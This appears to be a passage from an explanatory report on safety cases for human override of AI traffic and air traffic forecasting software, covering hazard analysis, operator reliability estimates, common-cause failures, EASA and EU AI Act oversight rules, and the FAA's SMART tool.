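1. The organisation knows which of the system's outputs could be hazardous.
2. A person will notice a hazardous output in time.
3. That person has the authority to override it and a control that works.
4. The fallback mode is safe.
5. The override creates no worse hazard than the one it removes.

The organisation can't rely on the override if any of the first four claims is false. Even if all four are true, the override could do more harm than good, because operators may use it too often or at the wrong times.

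Safety engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard by design. If they can't, they add a safety device, then a warning, and only then rely on procedures and training. An override relies mostly on warnings, procedures and training, so a safety case should first explain why the designers could not remove the hazard or block it automatically.

### Knowing which outputs are hazardous

The evidence for the first claim starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could hurt someone. In STPA, a widely used method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysts ask whether each command could cause harm if the system gives it, doesn't give it, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

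The command described earlier, for a longer green on the motorway exit road, could trap an ambulance on the cross street. Withholding the command or giving it late could let the queue reach the motorway. If it stops too soon, the queue can grow again after the operator has turned to something else. The analysts should then ask the same questions about the operator's override, which can also come too late or last too long.

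An authority can estimate how often hazardous outputs occur by running the system in shadow mode, on live data but without letting the output affect traffic. If the system runs for 3,000 hours (125 days) without a hazardous output, the authority can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 hours. This holds only if conditions stay the same, so a trial from April to August would provide no evidence about the rate in snow.

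Shadow mode also leaves the other claims largely untested. Nobody has to act on the output, so the trial doesn't show whether a busy operator would catch a mistake, or how drivers would have responded to a diversion that never appeared on a sign.

Analysts can support the first claim without knowing every cause of failure, because they can list hazardous outputs by what they do to traffic. This matters because a model trained on data can fail in ways nobody has thought of. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, accepts that engineers may find it hard to describe the behaviour of such software fully in advance. A forecast can be wrong for many reasons, but a signal controller can only give a movement too much green, too little, or green at the wrong time.

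This answer works less well for a whole network, where a diversion may be dangerous only because there is a hospital on the route. For the remaining risk, EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning suggests monitoring the system's output and switching to a conventional backup when something looks wrong. EASA allows this protection to make up for gaps in explaining the model or in checking how it learned, but not for gaps in the safety assessment itself. A system with an off switch therefore still needs a hazard analysis.

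### Noticing in time

Consider a turning lane with room for 12 cars. A forecast of light traffic has led the system to set the signals so that 360 cars an hour can turn, but 600 are arriving. The queue grows by four cars a minute and fills the lane in 180 seconds. After that, waiting cars block the lane beside it, where drivers going straight on may run into them. If the operator takes 60 seconds to notice and 40 to decide, and the signals take 30 to change, the time left is:

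180 − (60 + 40 + 30) = 50 seconds

That margin is fragile. If arrivals are 10% higher, at 660 an hour, the queue grows by five cars a minute and the lane fills in 144 seconds, leaving a margin of 14 seconds. If arrivals stay at the original rate but the operator's screen is a minute behind, the signals change 10 seconds too late.

The three times are averages, and a safety case needs to show how often the whole response finishes in time. Suppose their standard deviations are 25, 20 and 10 seconds. If the times vary independently and their total follows a bell curve, the override fails by taking longer than 180 seconds about 7% of the time, even though it has 50 seconds to spare on average. If a busy shift slows all three steps together, it fails about 18% of the time.

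Before running any trials, analysts can estimate how often people will fail by using human reliability assessment. HEART, a method that the British engineer Jeremy Williams introduced in the 1980s, starts with a basic error rate for a type of task and multiplies it for each condition that makes errors more likely. For switching a system to another state by following a procedure, the basic rate is 0.003. Time pressure can multiply this by up to 11, and an unfamiliar situation by up to 17. If the analyst judges that 40% of the full effect of time pressure applies, and 25% of the full effect of unfamiliarity, each multiplies the rate by five:

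0.003 × 5 × 5 = 0.075

The estimate rises from 3 errors in 1,000 attempts to 75, and the increase depends on two percentages that the analyst chose. The method is therefore more useful for identifying which conditions to improve than for proving that the error rate is acceptable.

Direct evidence comes from simulator trials with injected faults. Researchers might freeze a detector, delay the data feed or leave a road closure out of the forecast, then record whether operators notice and how long they take. As in training, the trials should include correct outputs that look odd, because otherwise an operator who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

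The number of trials an authority needs depends on the failure rate it wants to rule out. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability has to be 5% or less. Twenty-nine trials without a failure support a rate below 10%, because 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
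|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The authority must fix the number of trials beforehand and report every run. If the true failure rate is 10%, the chance of completing a set of 29 trials without a failure is only 4.7%. But if the authority discards each failed set and starts again, the chance of getting a set with no failures within ten attempts is 38%.

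Repeated trials with the same people also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If ten operators do 30 trials each, one who misunderstands the display may fail many times for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.1 between trials by the same operator, the 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 77 independent ones. If there are no failures, they support a claim that the failure rate is below about 4%, whereas 300 independent trials would support a claim of below 1%.

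A harder problem is that people in a simulator expect something to go wrong. If hazardous outputs occur once in 1,000 hours, an operator who works 1,600 hours a year might see one or two a year at work but five in an afternoon during a trial. Operators are therefore likely to perform better in the trial than in normal work.

Airport security partly solves this problem by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and recording how many the staff find. A control room could occasionally display a false recommendation in the same way, provided the software withdraws it before it can affect traffic. The tests also keep operators alert, so the measured failure rate no longer applies if the authority stops testing after approval.

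### Authority and a working control

The third claim needs evidence about the organisation and the equipment. A rota should show who may override the system on every shift, including when the supervisor is away. Engineers should test the override control from the operator's desk and measure the time from the command to the change in traffic control.

Confirmation steps make some mistakes less likely, but each one uses some of the 50 seconds. EASA recommends that a system display or read back what a person has entered before acting on it, so the person can correct it. The agency expects slips, such as pressing the wrong button, to matter more as staff spend more time acknowledging and approving AI output.

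An organisation must also control who may issue overrides. An ignorant or malicious operator, or someone with a stolen password, can cause a traffic jam or worse. Individual accounts and limits on the area each person can control reduce this risk. Requiring a second person's approval reduces it further, but if approval takes 60 seconds, the turning lane fills before the signals change. One solution is to let any qualified operator lengthen a green within preset limits, but require two people to approve a diversion that affects a whole corridor.

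Staff need an emergency way to take control if the log-in system fails. Engineers could provide a local switch behind a seal, with an alarm that alerts the supervisor when someone uses it. Drills should include this switch too, because it may not work if nobody has tried it in three years.

Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. This could happen even in an organisation with all the right documents. An operator may have written authority to override the system but hesitate to use it because the last person who did had to explain a 20-minute delay to an angry manager.

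An assessor can investigate this by interviewing operators and looking at how managers treated past overrides, especially unnecessary ones. If operators say they would phone a supervisor before overriding the system, the time calculation should include that call, even if the procedure lets them override without it. A confidential reporting scheme, similar to the FAA's voluntary programme for controllers to report safety concerns, could also reveal overrides that people wanted to make but didn't.

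### A fallback that can carry the traffic

For the fourth claim, the organisation has to show that traffic stays safe during the change to the fallback mode, while it is in use, and while the system is being restored. Operators first need to know which functions they have lost. EASA asks designers to tell users what failed, why, and how it affects the output, and to provide an alternative such as a backup system or a manual process.

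Switching to the fallback plan can be the most dangerous part of an override. If an air traffic forecast fails and managers stop departures, aircraft already in the air keep arriving. If a sector receives 36 aircraft an hour and each takes off at least 45 minutes before reaching it, another 27 will arrive before the restriction has any effect. Controllers must be able to handle those 27 without the forecast, even if the fallback plan allows fewer aircraft later.

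A fallback that relies on stored data, as at NATS in 2023, also has a time limit. The safety case should state how long the data last and what happens when they run out. It should name the person who decides when the repaired system is fit to use again.

Drills provide the most convincing evidence, but managers prefer to hold them when traffic is light. A successful drill at three on a Sunday morning doesn't show that the same staff could cope on a Friday afternoon, and a drill on Friday afternoon could put people at risk. Simulator drills with full traffic can provide some of the missing evidence. Live drills can start in quiet hours and move to busier ones as staff succeed, with traffic limited to what the fallback has already handled.

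A staged rollout works in a similar way. The authority might begin with recommendations at one junction, extend them to a few more, and only later let the system make changes itself. It should decide beforehand what result would stop the expansion, because a team working to a launch date will tend to find reasons to continue.

The evidence that the manual fallback works goes out of date faster than the evidence for the software. Staff who used to set timings by hand leave, and their replacements may have used only the new system. An authority therefore has to repeat the drills, and after a few years it may find that its staff can no longer carry out the documented fallback.

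### When one fault defeats two protections

Safety cases often multiply failure rates. Suppose the system produces a hazardous output once in 1,000 hours, the operator misses one in ten, and an independent safety limit fails one time in 1,000. The rate at which a hazardous output gets past both is:

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million hours

A safety case can count two protections as separate only if their failures are independent. In a common-cause failure, one fault defeats both. For example, the operator's screen and the safety limit may both depend on the same detectors. If the detectors stop reporting a queue, the screen will not show it and the limit will not respond to it.

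Now suppose a fault in the shared data feed defeats the limit in 5% of the cases that the operator misses. In the other 95%, the limit still fails one time in 1,000. The rate becomes:

1/1,000 × 1/10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 1 in 196,000 hours

That is about 50 times higher. A road authority with 100 such sites running day and night would have four or five hazardous events every year instead of one in 11 years.

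Making the safety limit ten times more reliable would reduce the rate by less than 2%, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared feed. Halving the share of cases in which the feed defeats the limit would nearly halve the rate. A second feed from different detectors is therefore likely to be a better investment than a more reliable limit.

Engineers can look for shared faults by tracing everything the two protections use, including power, clocks, maps, communication links and maintenance staff. They can then disconnect each item in a test and see what stops working. The conflict monitor in a signal cabinet and the interlocking on a railway protect strongly against particular conflicts because they check the lamps or the track directly and don't use the traffic forecast. EASA says that a safety assessment may need to require a protection to be independent of the AI it protects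 against.

People can share a failure too. If an operator misses one hazardous output in ten and a supervisor also checks, it is tempting to multiply the rates and expect both to miss one in 100. But the supervisor sees the same screen and may trust the operator. THERP, a human reliability method from the American nuclear industry, adjusts for this. For high dependence, the probability that the second person also fails is:

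(1 + second person's usual failure rate) ÷ 2 = (1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.55

The operator and the supervisor then both miss about one hazardous output in 18, so the supervisor catches less than half of what the operator misses. A supervisor with a separate source of information, such as a camera or a phone call to a patrol car, would help more than another person looking at the same screen.

The 5% and the level of dependence are both estimates, and an optimistic engineer can choose low values. Leaving dependence out assumes that it is zero. A safety case should show how the result changes over a plausible range of values.

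### Comparing the override with having none

The fifth claim compares traffic with the override against traffic without it. Suppose a system gives one hazardous output every 1,000 hours and operators miss one in ten of them. Over 10,000 hours, the system gives ten hazardous outputs and the operators catch nine. Suppose they also override 400 harmless outputs in that time. If one in 50 of those overrides creates a hazard of similar severity, the operators remove nine hazards and create eight. If one in 40 does, they create ten, and people would be safer without the override.

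Evaluators need to account for the hazards the override itself creates, such as signals changing back and forth, two operators giving different instructions, or someone forgetting that a manual plan is still running. Checking that everyone followed the rules won't find them all. The FAA acknowledges that its air traffic organisation used to judge risk mainly by whether operations complied with the rules or kept aircraft apart, and that compliant operations sometimes added risk.

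Critics can reasonably object that nobody could measure such rare hazards well enough to make this comparison. The authority would need to observe about 30 million hours without an event to show that a rate is below 1 in 10 million hours, which would take more than 3,000 years at one site.

The best available approach is to test each part of the argument separately and track warning signs that occur more often than collisions. A road authority can record how often a queue comes within 50 metres of the motorway, and an air traffic service can record how often a sector exceeds its planned load. If these events become rarer at sites with the new arrangement but not at similar sites without it, that is some evidence that the arrangement helps. However, the collision rate still has to be calculated, and its accuracy depends on how well near misses predict crashes.

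### What an override log can't show

Once the system is running, an authority can keep a log of overrides. It can't tell from the log alone how often people were right, because traffic follows only one plan at a time and the authority never sees how the rejected plan would have turned out.

Suppose operators lengthened the green on an exit road 100 times last year, against the system's advice, and the queue reached the motorway on five of those occasions. The log would not show how often the queue would have reached the motorway without the overrides. If it would have done so 60 times, the operators prevented 55 dangerous queues. If it would have done so the same five times, they only lengthened the wait on the cross street 100 times.

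A log also leaves out cases where the system was wrong and nobody objected. To estimate these missed overrides, an authority must review a sample of the outputs that operators accepted. If reviewers check 200 of the year's 10,000 accepted outputs and find two that someone should have stopped, the best estimate for the year is 100 missed overrides. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be anywhere from about 12 to about 360.

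The recorded reasons can mislead too, because an operator who chooses "bad forecast" from a menu after a crash already knows what happened. The log may also miss workarounds such as the London signallers' reminders.

The log is much more useful if it records the forecast, the data behind it, how old the data were, what the operator could see and when each command took effect. Engineers can then replay the case in a simulator with and without the override. However, errors in the simulator can make the replay misleading. For example, if the forecasting software and the simulator both overestimate how many cars can get through a blocked junction, the replay will wrongly show that the operator should have accepted the forecast.

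Reviewers should judge each case without knowing the outcome or who made the decision, because knowing that a crash occurred makes the warning signs look obvious. An authority could also choose between the two plans at random, but only when both are safe. After 200 disagreements, it could compare the average delay in the 100 cases that followed the operator with that in the 100 that followed the software. This would be a fair test of delay, but it would provide almost no evidence about collisions.

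Logs are also evidence about system failures, if the failure doesn't erase them. EASA asks that logs of users' errors survive any shutdown and that the system delete them only when the operator requests it. A safety case should probably go further and prevent the people under review from deleting them.

### What aviation frameworks ask

Several official frameworks require parts of this argument, but none of the main ones sets out how to prove all five claims for an AI traffic forecast.

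The US FAA manages risk in air traffic control in five steps: describe the system, identify the hazards, analyse the risk, assess it and treat it. The people responsible for a change also set safety targets and a monitoring plan, so they can later compare the predicted risk with what happened. A separate FAA office independently oversees the organisation that runs air traffic. The current FAA manual, published in July 2026, has no separate chapter on AI. A forecasting tool goes through the same process as other changes, and the team assessing it must work out what evidence would be enough to show that people will notice its mistakes.

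The European Union's equivalent is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017), which has applied since January 2020. It covers changes to the "functional system", meaning people, procedures and equipment. Cutting the staff who would take over after a failure can therefore require a new assessment even if the software doesn't change. Organisations must notify the authority of changes. Some need its approval before use, but routine ones don't, according to AACR, Romania's aviation authority.

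Under the regulation, a provider of air traffic services must use documents and evidence to argue that the change will meet its safety criteria and continue to meet them, which is close to a safety case. Providers of other services, such as data, make a narrower assessment of whether the service behaves as specified. A forecast supplier might therefore prove that the forecast's error stays within the agreed limit, while the air traffic service provider still has to prove that controllers will cope when an error within that limit matters. The regulation predates the current generation of AI and has no separate test for it.

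EASA has been developing that test. It sorts AI into three levels: Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 shares the work under human oversight, and Level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human involvement in real time. A tool that only recommends reroutes would normally belong in Level 1. The 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. Besides the backup, failure messages and logs described above, it suggests letting users switch off an AI function "when relevant", so that wrong outputs don't distract them. The guidance is not legally binding, and it sets no figure for how quickly or how often a person must catch an error.

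In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue, which adds Level 3 and more kinds of AI. It took comments until 12 August. Some of the systems it covers would operate with the user somewhere else or with no user present. For those systems, the second and third claims would have to depend on an automatic monitor or a remote operator.

Binding rules are further off. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual parts of aviation.

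EASA also gave regulators a list of questions at a conference in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026. They include whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, and how the applicant has dealt with alerts, overrides and training. EASA warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The same paper allows some tools to skip formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. An applicant cannot count a traffic manager as that verifier if the manager has only 45 seconds to check a recommendation against the data that produced it, because that check is neither full nor independent.

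A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, is preparing a standard for developing equipment that uses machine learning. The standard will be called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, and the committee's remit includes ground systems as well as aircraft. SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate report, also a draft due that day, covers human factors, so an organisation that follows only the main standard may produce good evidence about the software and very little about the person who has to overrule it.

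### Rail standards and the York methods

European railways use EN 50126, whose two main parts date from 2017, to manage a system's reliability and safety from first idea to removal. A companion standard, EN 50129, covers safety cases for signalling. *Digital Train Control* (Erskine and Milburn, 2019) points out that engineers originally wrote this family of standards mainly for systems whose output follows predictably from their input. EN 50126 asks engineers to consider human factors, but they must still work out for themselves how to show that a dispatcher will notice a bad forecast.

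Erskine and Milburn also report that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends against using AI in safety functions at every level except the lowest, where it makes no recommendation either way. However, the entry in the 2010 edition covers only AI that corrects faults. A railway can often avoid the problem by keeping its forecasting software outside the safety functions and relying on the interlocking to stop conflicting routes. It then has to check that staff don't start using the forecast for safety decisions when the signalling fails.

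When railway equipment can't deal with a hazard, the safety case assigns the job to people, usually as a task in the rule book. The British manual that collects the rules for train drivers is 948 pages long. Every safety case that relies on an operator to intervene adds another task, and each may look reasonable by itself. Someone has to check whether one person can carry out all the tasks that different safety cases have assigned, particularly if a single power failure would require several at once.

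The University of York has published methods that come closer to a complete argument. AMLAS, from 2021, guides developers through a safety case for a machine learning component, including its requirements, training data, testing and use. It starts from safety requirements already set for the component. For a queue forecast, one requirement might limit how often it underestimates the queue by more than 20 vehicles. If the hazard analysis missed the short turning lane, following AMLAS won't reveal it.

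SACE, which York published in 2022, covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. Developers who follow it identify hazardous situations, justify how the system will operate safely, and show what happens when the system leaves the conditions they designed it for. A handover to a person would belong in that last part of the argument. Both methods are voluntary. They give an organisation a structure for its evidence, but the organisation still has to run trials to measure how often its operators notice a full turning lane within 60 seconds.

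## When the law requires human oversight of traffic AI

The York methods are voluntary, but European law will soon make human oversight compulsory for some traffic software. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which the European Union adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" AI systems. A road authority therefore first has to work out whether its software is high-risk, which is often unclear for a forecasting tool. The nearest American equivalent, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, binds federal agencies but not the cities and states that run most traffic lights.

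### How the AI Act reaches road traffic

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI intended as a "safety component" in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, these uses are included because a failure could endanger lives and disrupt social and economic activity.

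In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger health, safety or property. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

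Software that lengthens a green light to keep a queue off the motorway has a safety purpose. Software meant only to cut average delay could still qualify if a malfunction would make traffic queue back onto the motorway.

The provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, sets its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would base this on the manuals, contracts and sales material together. A company therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its brochure.

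### What Article 14 demands

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The measures have to suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. They must enable the people in charge to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
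- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together, the two articles cover much of the safety case's third claim, that the operator has the authority to override and a working control. They give less support to the second claim, that someone will notice a hazardous output in time, because neither sets a time limit or a detection rate. An authority could train its operators about automation bias and install a stop button without measuring whether those operators notice a bad timing plan before the turning lane fills.

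A safe state is harder to define for traffic than for a machine. A robot arm can stop moving, but vehicles keep arriving after someone stops the signal software, so the stop button has to start a safe fallback mode.

Providers of road traffic systems check their own compliance with these requirements, and the Act does not require an outside body to confirm the result. Technical standards could eventually define effective oversight, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

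### Where the Commission draws the line

In its May 2026 draft guidelines, the European Commission classifies AI that monitors road traffic and adjusts traffic lights accordingly as high-risk. An adaptive signal system like SCOOT would fit that description if it meets the AI Act's definition of AI. A platform that analyses live traffic data to help improve flow is not high-risk, because it provides insights and does not directly trigger changes that could affect safety.

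The Commission's general test is whether the AI directly protects the physical integrity of infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous situation or stopping an operation before it causes harm. This test is narrower than the Act's explanatory text, because *Recital 55* describes safety components as systems that directly protect either the infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property. For example, a driver could die by running into a motorway queue even though the queue damages no infrastructure.

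The recital also describes safety components as not necessary for the infrastructure to function. The Commission counts a system that detects overweight vehicles on weak bridges as a safety component, comparing it to an emergency button that the bridge can work without. But it cites the same feature as a reason to exclude the flow platform, since traffic systems can function without it.

For infrastructure, the European Commission's draft guidance treats AI as a safety component only if it performs a safety function, whereas the amended Act also covers AI whose failure would endanger people. The Commission does apply this second test to products. In its example, AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, software that optimises traffic flow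 should qualify if its failure could cause a queue on a motorway.

### Critical entities, backups and human approval

Under the draft guidelines, road traffic AI is high-risk only if its intended user is a road authority or operator of intelligent transport systems that a member state has identified as a "critical entity". The term comes from a 2022 directive on keeping essential services running, which gave governments until July 2026 to identify such entities. A public body can be excluded if traffic management is not an essential part of its work. The same signal software might therefore be high-risk in a capital city but not in a small town, even if both have a short motorway exit road.

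A supplier may not know which customers are critical entities, since governments can keep this status confidential. The European Commission suggests that suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that buyers can require this in contracts without revealing their status.

Assessors should also consider whether a backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. A conflict monitor, for example, can't stop a queue from reaching a motorway, but a second queue detector might if it doesn't share a data feed with the software it backs up.

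Having a person approve each action does not by itself remove a system's high-risk status, because under the Commission's rule, human involvement can't change the purpose for which the provider intends the system. A system classified as high-risk must have human oversight.

Human involvement can still help a provider show that the system performs only a minor task. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. Software that looks up the standing instructions for a road closure might qualify as preparatory, but software that recommends a particular response would not, because the Commission considers a specific recommendation to play a decisive role.

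### A forecast that staff nearly always adopt

Suppose a city buys software that forecasts queues after a crash and recommends a diversion. An operator has to approve each plan, and last year the operators approved 490 out of 500. One of the plans, approved in four seconds, sent traffic past a hospital, and an ambulance then spent ten minutes in the queue.

By comparison with the flow platform, this software is not high-risk, because the operator triggers the change. But if the city let the software change the lights without approval, it would closely resemble the system that the Commission classifies as high-risk. The classification would then depend on the approval step alone, although the Commission says that adding a human can't by itself keep a system from being high-risk.

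A tool for improving flow has the same purpose with or without an approval step. The Commission's reply would therefore be weak if it argued that its rule about humans applies only to systems that already have a listed purpose, and that such a tool never had one.

The amended Act has a better test: whether a malfunction would endanger people. The Commission lists blocked ambulances among the dangers of a malfunction in its example of a traffic control system that communicates with road users. A bad diversion plan can also block ambulances, and an operator who spends four seconds on it is unlikely to prevent that. On this reading, the software is a safety component. The supplier could still argue that a trained operator is there to catch the software's mistakes before they block an ambulance. Even the final guidelines won't settle the argument, because they are not binding. As the European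 Commission notes, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The 98% approval rate doesn't show how to classify the software either, because the plans may have been excellent or the operators may not have read them. The provider also has to classify the software before selling it, when no approval rate exists yet.

The city's later choices can change the classification. If the city moves from management by consent to management by exception, and the change gives the software a new, high-risk purpose, the city takes on the provider's duties.

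### Arguments about the line

One argument for the Commission's line is the burden of compliance. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep detailed documentation and assess their compliance before sale. Requiring this for a tool that only draws a congestion map would delay useful software and prevent little harm. Another argument is that a supplier knows before the sale whether its software can change a traffic light, but not how carefully each customer will check its advice. EU legislators shared some of these concerns, and amended the definition because they thought the old wording might classify too many systems as high-risk.

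Critics can reply that advice may control traffic in practice. The controllers at Shannon, for example, may not have fully evaluated the advice they accepted in complex traffic. Article 14 mentions automation bias particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations, yet the Commission's line would leave many of these systems outside Article 14. That line also gives suppliers a reason to add an approval button, even if no one has time to think before pressing it.

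The influence of advice varies by workplace, and many of the Chicago bus drivers did not follow it. But a rule that exempts advice in general relies on people checking it, and the human performance studies give little reason to assume that busy people will.

A road authority can write the Article 14 list into its contract for an advisory tool before the law is settled, and add the detection trials that Article 14 leaves out. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, even when the AI is not high-risk, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

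### What the road traffic sector asked for

ERTICO, a European public-private partnership on intelligent transport, hosts a traffic management platform called TM2.0. In an open letter to the European AI Office, TM2.0 asked for practical guidance on using AI in traffic management and for consistent classification based on intended use and operating context. It also asked for a proportionate approach to risk that distinguishes advisory tools from autonomous systems with safety-critical effects.

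TM2.0's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, a position paper written in 2023 while the law was still under negotiation, explains the reasoning. TM2.0, which had 42 public and private members at the time, argued that risk depends on a system's "functional space", meaning the actions it is able to trigger. If a separate rule discards any speed advice outside the range of 20 to 50 km/h, for example, no error in the AI can produce advice to drive at 130. The platform rated several uses on this basis:

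| Use of AI | Who triggers the change | TM2.0's rating of safety criticality | Example in the Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting congestion | The traffic authority | Low | Not high-risk if it only provides analysis |
| Advising whether to open or close a lane after an incident | The operator | Low | None |
| Adaptive signals that can't show conflicting greens | The software | Low | High-risk |
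| Adaptive speed limits | The software | Medium | None |
| Adaptive signals with no built-in safety mechanism | The software | High | High-risk |

TM2.0 and the Commission differ most over ordinary adaptive signals. TM2.0 rates their risk as low because the equipment blocks conflicting green lights, while the Commission doesn't distinguish between signals with and without this protection. The Commission's position is safer here, since the protection doesn't prevent dangerous queues.

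In TM2.0's speed limit example, signs that alternate between 110 and 30 km/h along a road would increase the risk of accidents, even though each sign shows a permitted speed. The functional space therefore has to limit combinations and sequences of actions as well as single actions. The low ratings for forecasting and incident advice depend on a person making the final decision, but TM2.0 gives no evidence of how often that person would catch a mistake.

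### The separate route for rail and aviation

Point 2 of Annex III covers road traffic but not rail or air traffic. AI for rail or air traffic can be high-risk under the Act's rules on regulated products. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* page explains that the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by listed EU legislation, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent body.

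The European Commission lists onboard train AI that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments as an example of a safety component. Software that forecasts delays for a dispatcher fits the definition less well, especially if the interlocking blocks any unsafe route the dispatcher requests.

Even when rail or aviation AI is high-risk, Article 14 does not apply to it directly. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, into account when it writes rules for these sectors. In July 2026, the EU extended this duty to more parts of its main aviation law. The binding details for an air traffic forecast will therefore come from aviation rules, such as those EASA is preparing. Those rules may differ from Article 14, because the EU only has to take the Act's requirements into account.

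### Draft guidelines and postponed dates

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described the guidelines as a draft in September 2026, after the consultation had closed on 23 July. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. It will have to revise the text to match the new definition of a safety component, which became law two months after the draft appeared.

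The amended Act confirms the new dates:

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including road traffic | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* gives December 2027 as the date for traffic management infrastructure. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the law is expected to take full effect.

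If a high-risk system is on the market before the duties for it take effect, they apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. So a city that installs adaptive signals in 2027 may have until 2030, while a private motorway company with an older system might never have to comply if it doesn't significantly change the design.

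### Federal agencies in the United States

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern how US federal agencies use AI. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact. In transport, these include safety-critical functions of traffic control and other systems that control physical transit, and the movement of vehicles or aircraft that could seriously injure someone. An agency can determine that a particular system covered by this presumption is not high-impact, but it must document why.

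As in the EU, human oversight alone does not remove a system from the high-impact class. But the American definition deals better with tools that only give advice. If staff approve 98% of a tool's recommendations and have little other information, its output is probably a principal basis for their decisions, even though they trigger every change themselves. The agency would still have to decide whether those decisions significantly affect safety.

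Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. It must also complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, data quality, possible effects and costs. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk.

Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for declining performance and harm. Operators need enough training to interpret the output and act on it. The agency must provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

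Like Article 14, the memorandum does not specify how often or how quickly an operator must catch an error. An agency could measure this during the testing the memorandum requires, for example by introducing faults in a simulator, but an agency that tests only the software's accuracy could claim to have met that requirement.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing, based on a risk assessment, why following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilot projects can also be exempt if the officer approves them and they are limited in size and duration. The FAA is a federal agency, so the memorandum applies to its use of AI, including SMART, discussed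 below.

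## The FAA's SMART tool as a test case

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) is software the FAA uses to predict where air traffic will exceed capacity, so that planners can change routes and departure times before flights leave. The FAA relies on a series of people to catch the software's mistakes. Since SMART launched in September 2026, members of Congress have been asking how well this safeguard works, and the FAA has published few answers.

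### What SMART does

Air traffic staff have had to gather weather, airport capacity and other data from separate systems, often using many screens and spreadsheets, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). SMART combines about 200 data streams. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control* lists weather patterns, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing among them. The software runs in the cloud and updates its forecasts and recommendations throughout the day, according to the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*.

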